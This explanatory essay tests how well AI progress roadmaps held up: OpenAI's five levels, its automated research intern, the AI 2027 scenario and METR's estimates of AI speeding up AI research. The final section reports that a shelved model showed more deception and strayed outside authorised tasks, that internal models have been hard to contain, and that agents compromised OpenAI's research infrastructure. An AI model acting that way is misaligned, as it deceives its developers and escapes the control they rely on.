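| Level | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's article |
|---|---|---|
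| 1, chatbots | Conversational language | Talks with people |
| 2, reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate |
| 3, agents | Can take actions | Can spend several days acting for a user |
| 4, innovators | Can aid in invention | Can develop innovations |
| 5, organisations | Can do the work of an organisation | Same |

Read literally, the document's definitions describe stages that AI systems had already reached out of order before OpenAI wrote them. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was aiding invention by 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. In 2023, ChatGPT could take actions such as browsing the web and running code. Yet OpenAI told its staff in July 2024 that it was still at level 1 and approaching level 2, so it must have meant something closer to Bloomberg's version.

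By Bloomberg's definitions, AI has reached four of the five levels. OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and the model beat people with doctorates on a test of science questions. September 2024 is therefore a reasonable date for level 2, though a sceptic could choose the mathematics results of 2025 instead. Agents that carried out tasks on the web went on sale in 2025, but they did not work for days at a time. The clearest early case of an innovator is the OpenAI model that in May 2026 disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős.

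Level 5 is the hardest level to assign a date to because organisations differ so much. A two-person translation agency and a car manufacturer both count as organisations, and AI may already be able to do most of the agency's work. *Misnaming and other issues*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the upper levels describe superintelligence, although Bloomberg had presented the scale as one of human-level AI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where artificial general intelligence (AGI) would fall on the scale. OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, but that standard does not appear in any of the five levels.

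### Ten thousand agents and one proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question, open for roughly 90 years, was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof by an internal OpenAI system that the equations can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution stops being smooth, within a finite time. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, the proof-checking language.

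TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. That run bears on three levels. It lasted nearly four days, which meets the "several days" in the definition of an agent. The result is an innovation, and 10,000 agents working on one project closely resemble an organisation.

The agents didn't have to be dependable, though, because a program such as Lean can check a proof, so a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had one chance in 2,000 of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be over 99 percent (1 − 0.9995^10,000). OpenAI's agents worked together instead of making separate attempts, but the same logic applies to any step that a computer can check. By contrast, an agent that files an expense claim correctly one time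 in 2,000 is useless, because nobody can easily tell which claim is correct.

OpenAI's agents were also a narrow kind of organisation. A company has to decide what to work on, deal with customers and suppliers, and notice when its plans have gone wrong. The agents had one goal, which people had stated precisely decades earlier. The run shows that AI systems can divide up a very large task, an important part of level 5, but not that they can do an organisation's work.

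Credit for the proof is in dispute. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026), researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had profited from leaked details of their research. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI denies having seen their unpublished work. The dispute also affects which level the run reached, because if the agents started from a method people had devised, the run is closer to "can aid in invention" than to "can develop innovations". The outcome of the dispute doesn't affect the Erdős result.

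### Whether the levels held

The case that the levels held is that chatbots came out in 2022, reasoners in 2024, agents in 2025 and innovators in 2026, while no AI yet does all the work of an organisation of any size. Those dates give an order score of 1, with four of the five levels reached.

The argument that agents and innovators overlapped depends on the word "days". If the 88-hour run was the first in which agents worked for several days, then innovators arrived four months before agents, and the score falls to (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8, the same as for the levels of driving automation. This order isn't certain, because software agents may well have worked for that long earlier in 2026.

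The five levels of OpenAI's scale (chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations) form ten pairs, but only two of them really test the predicted order. Four pairs include chatbots, which already existed when OpenAI drew up the scale. Three more put organisations last, and a system that can do everything an organisation does would also have to solve problems and act. Reasoners could hardly come after innovators either. Of the remaining two pairs, reasoners did come before agents, at least on Bloomberg's definitions, and the order of agents and innovators depends on what an agent has to be able to do.

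The evidence on dependability suggests that the levels overlap. OpenAI's researchers are among the most experienced users of agents, yet the company reported in September 2026 that over half of successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Most businesses haven't deployed agents. AI was proving new theorems while agents still often needed help with a day's work. The levels rank abilities by how impressive they are, but whether people can rely on an ability depends more on how easily they can check the result.

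The levels can fairly be read as describing only the first arrival of each capability, and on that measure they did well. But a manager who read the scale in 2024 would probably have assumed, wrongly, that agents would be ready for everyday work before AI started making discoveries.

### The research intern and the AI researcher

OpenAI's second sequence has two stages, both with dates. On 28 October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. The Information attributes the same forecast to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman called the later date an "internal goal" and said the company might miss it.

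Each stage includes the ones before it, since a system that can run a research project can also do an intern's share of the work. So only the dates and definitions are worth testing.

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal, an automated research intern. It defines this as AI that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI judged its own success using its own goal, definition and measurements. It also points out that the definition is limited, because the tasks are well defined, a person directs the work and it lasts days, not months.

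OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how much its researchers use agents:

- By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.
- The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though the available computing power had also grown.
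- Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, on tasks where OpenAI could establish the outcome.

The first three figures measure activity, which could rise without research going any faster, as OpenAI acknowledges. The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI's figure for interventions covers tasks of up to eight hours, well short of the few days in its definition. Still, human interns also need help more than once a day. OpenAI probably met the goal, on a natural reading of "intern", in the month it had named. Few of the forecasts in this record were met on time.

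The AI researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028 would be a much bigger step. In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) took it to mean AI that handles entire research projects by itself. OpenAI reports "strong progress", but people still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

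That small fraction may reflect habit more than ability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model decided what to try and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill could not decide the result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

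The test result is strong evidence that the March 2028 goal is within reach, because choosing experiments is one of the skills people expected AI to learn late. But the test supplied the eight questions. Researchers also have to find questions worth asking and abandon the wrong ones, which a benchmark can't easily measure.

### The dated steps of AI 2027

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025. Its main authors work at the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from clumsy agents in 2025 to superintelligence in late 2027.

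| Step | Date in the scenario | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents impress in demonstrations but are unreliable in use | Mid-2025 | Arrived on time |
| A model is "great at helping with AI research" | Late 2025 | Partly, with much more help on coding than on the rest |
| AI automates much of coding | Early 2026 | Arrived on time, by the team's own grading |
| China's government pools its AI projects | Mid-2026 | Had not happened by August |
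| AI takes some jobs | Late 2026 | Under way, but hard to date |
| AI automates coding completely | Early 2027 | Not due |
| AI outdoes human AI researchers, then reaches superintelligence | Late 2027 | Not due |

The jobs step shows how a vague stage can change the score. Call centre employment has been falling since about the end of 2024, before the scenario came out, and AI is probably part of the reason. If that counts as AI taking some jobs, the step had already happened when Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted it. Without the late-2025 step, which only partly happened, the four remaining steps due by now make six pairs. With the early date for the jobs step, three pairs are in the right order and three in the wrong order, so the order score is 0. If the jobs step dates from late 2026 instead, five pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so the score is 0.67.

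The missing Chinese step causes a wrong pair in both versions. It is the only one of the four steps that depends on a government's decision rather than on what AI can do or how companies use it.

The scenario defines its later steps precisely, which is rare. The forecasters call a system an *Automated Coder* if the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They call it a *Superhuman AI Researcher* if the company would rather do research with its AI alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. These definitions avoid arguments about benchmarks, but no company has to make either choice, so an outsider would have to guess what it would prefer. OpenAI's need to keep steering its agents suggests that no system had become an Automated Coder by September 2026.

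### How the forecasters graded themselves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's figures with reality and expresses each result as a pace relative to the prediction. The scenario had OpenAI-like companies reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took six months, reaching it in October, so its pace was roughly a third of that predicted. But its annual revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

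Across all categories, progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the scenario's last phase, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the increase may come from the team removing older predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. On one of these benchmarks, which tests fixing real software faults, the best model had achieved only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Removing old predictions is sensible for measuring current speed, but it means the two estimates aren't comparable.

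The team's forecasts moved much more than its grades did:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario has complete automation of coding in early 2027 |
| Early 2026 | Complete automation of coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | An even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
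| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 (the whole team) |

The dates up to August are medians, meaning the forecaster thought an earlier date as likely as a later one, except for the scenario's 2027, which was never a median. Scott Alexander, one of the team, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 by publication, and suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining that 2027 was the single most likely year. That position is coherent, but it means the forecast would look accurate whether superintelligence arrived in 2027, as in the scenario, or in 2029, close to the medians.

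The press covered the early-2026 dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team had pushed autonomous coding back to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Ten months later, the team's forecast was back to 2027, for a harder milestone than coding. If the first published version is the one scored, the scenario can't be judged until the end of 2027, and the revisions since then mainly show how little anyone knew about the date.

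### How much AI speeds up AI research

The November revision is based largely on one 11-week investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible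 interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger effect on the researchers themselves. The argument has two steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because they find better methods. If each contributes half of the progress and AI speeds up only the methods, these have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (½ + 3 × ½ = 2).
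2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work. Tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much work.

Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, and the current figure at perhaps ten, because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The agreement between these figures is limited evidence that they are right, since Cotra's depends on rough assumptions and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial, experienced software developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

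Using METR's figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given this a chance of under 4 percent. In every earlier review, they had judged the scenario too fast. If METR is right, they underestimated the measure that mattered most to their forecast.

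A company's own published threshold was no easier to apply. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities advancing at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. In the week of METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, interpreted the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed an earlier warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

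### Models that stay inside the company

These timetables mostly predict what AI will be able to do inside a laboratory, and when the public can use it is increasingly a separate question. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay was short in this case.

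The delay between developing a model and releasing it may not stay short. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies' internal models are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Axios doesn't say how many employees doubt that the models can be released safely, and worried employees are more likely to talk to reporters, so the share who hold this view is unknown.

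On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it limited work on Astra to more secure systems, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59 percent in the following week, but researchers' increased use of other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. A safety restriction on one model can therefore delay that model's release without slowing the company's research much.

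A company can reach a stage on a roadmap without outsiders being able to tell when, and may never deploy the AI that got there. If the companies don't release their best models, AI could do most of the research at a few laboratories while their customers still use weaker agents that need regular help. None of the three sequences includes that possibility as a stage.

The AI Futures Project at least states that its forecasts since August 2026 describe what will happen if companies go as fast as is technically feasible. If Anthropic or OpenAI deliberately slows down in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears, the forecast will not have failed, but nobody will be able to tell whether it would have come true without the slowdown.
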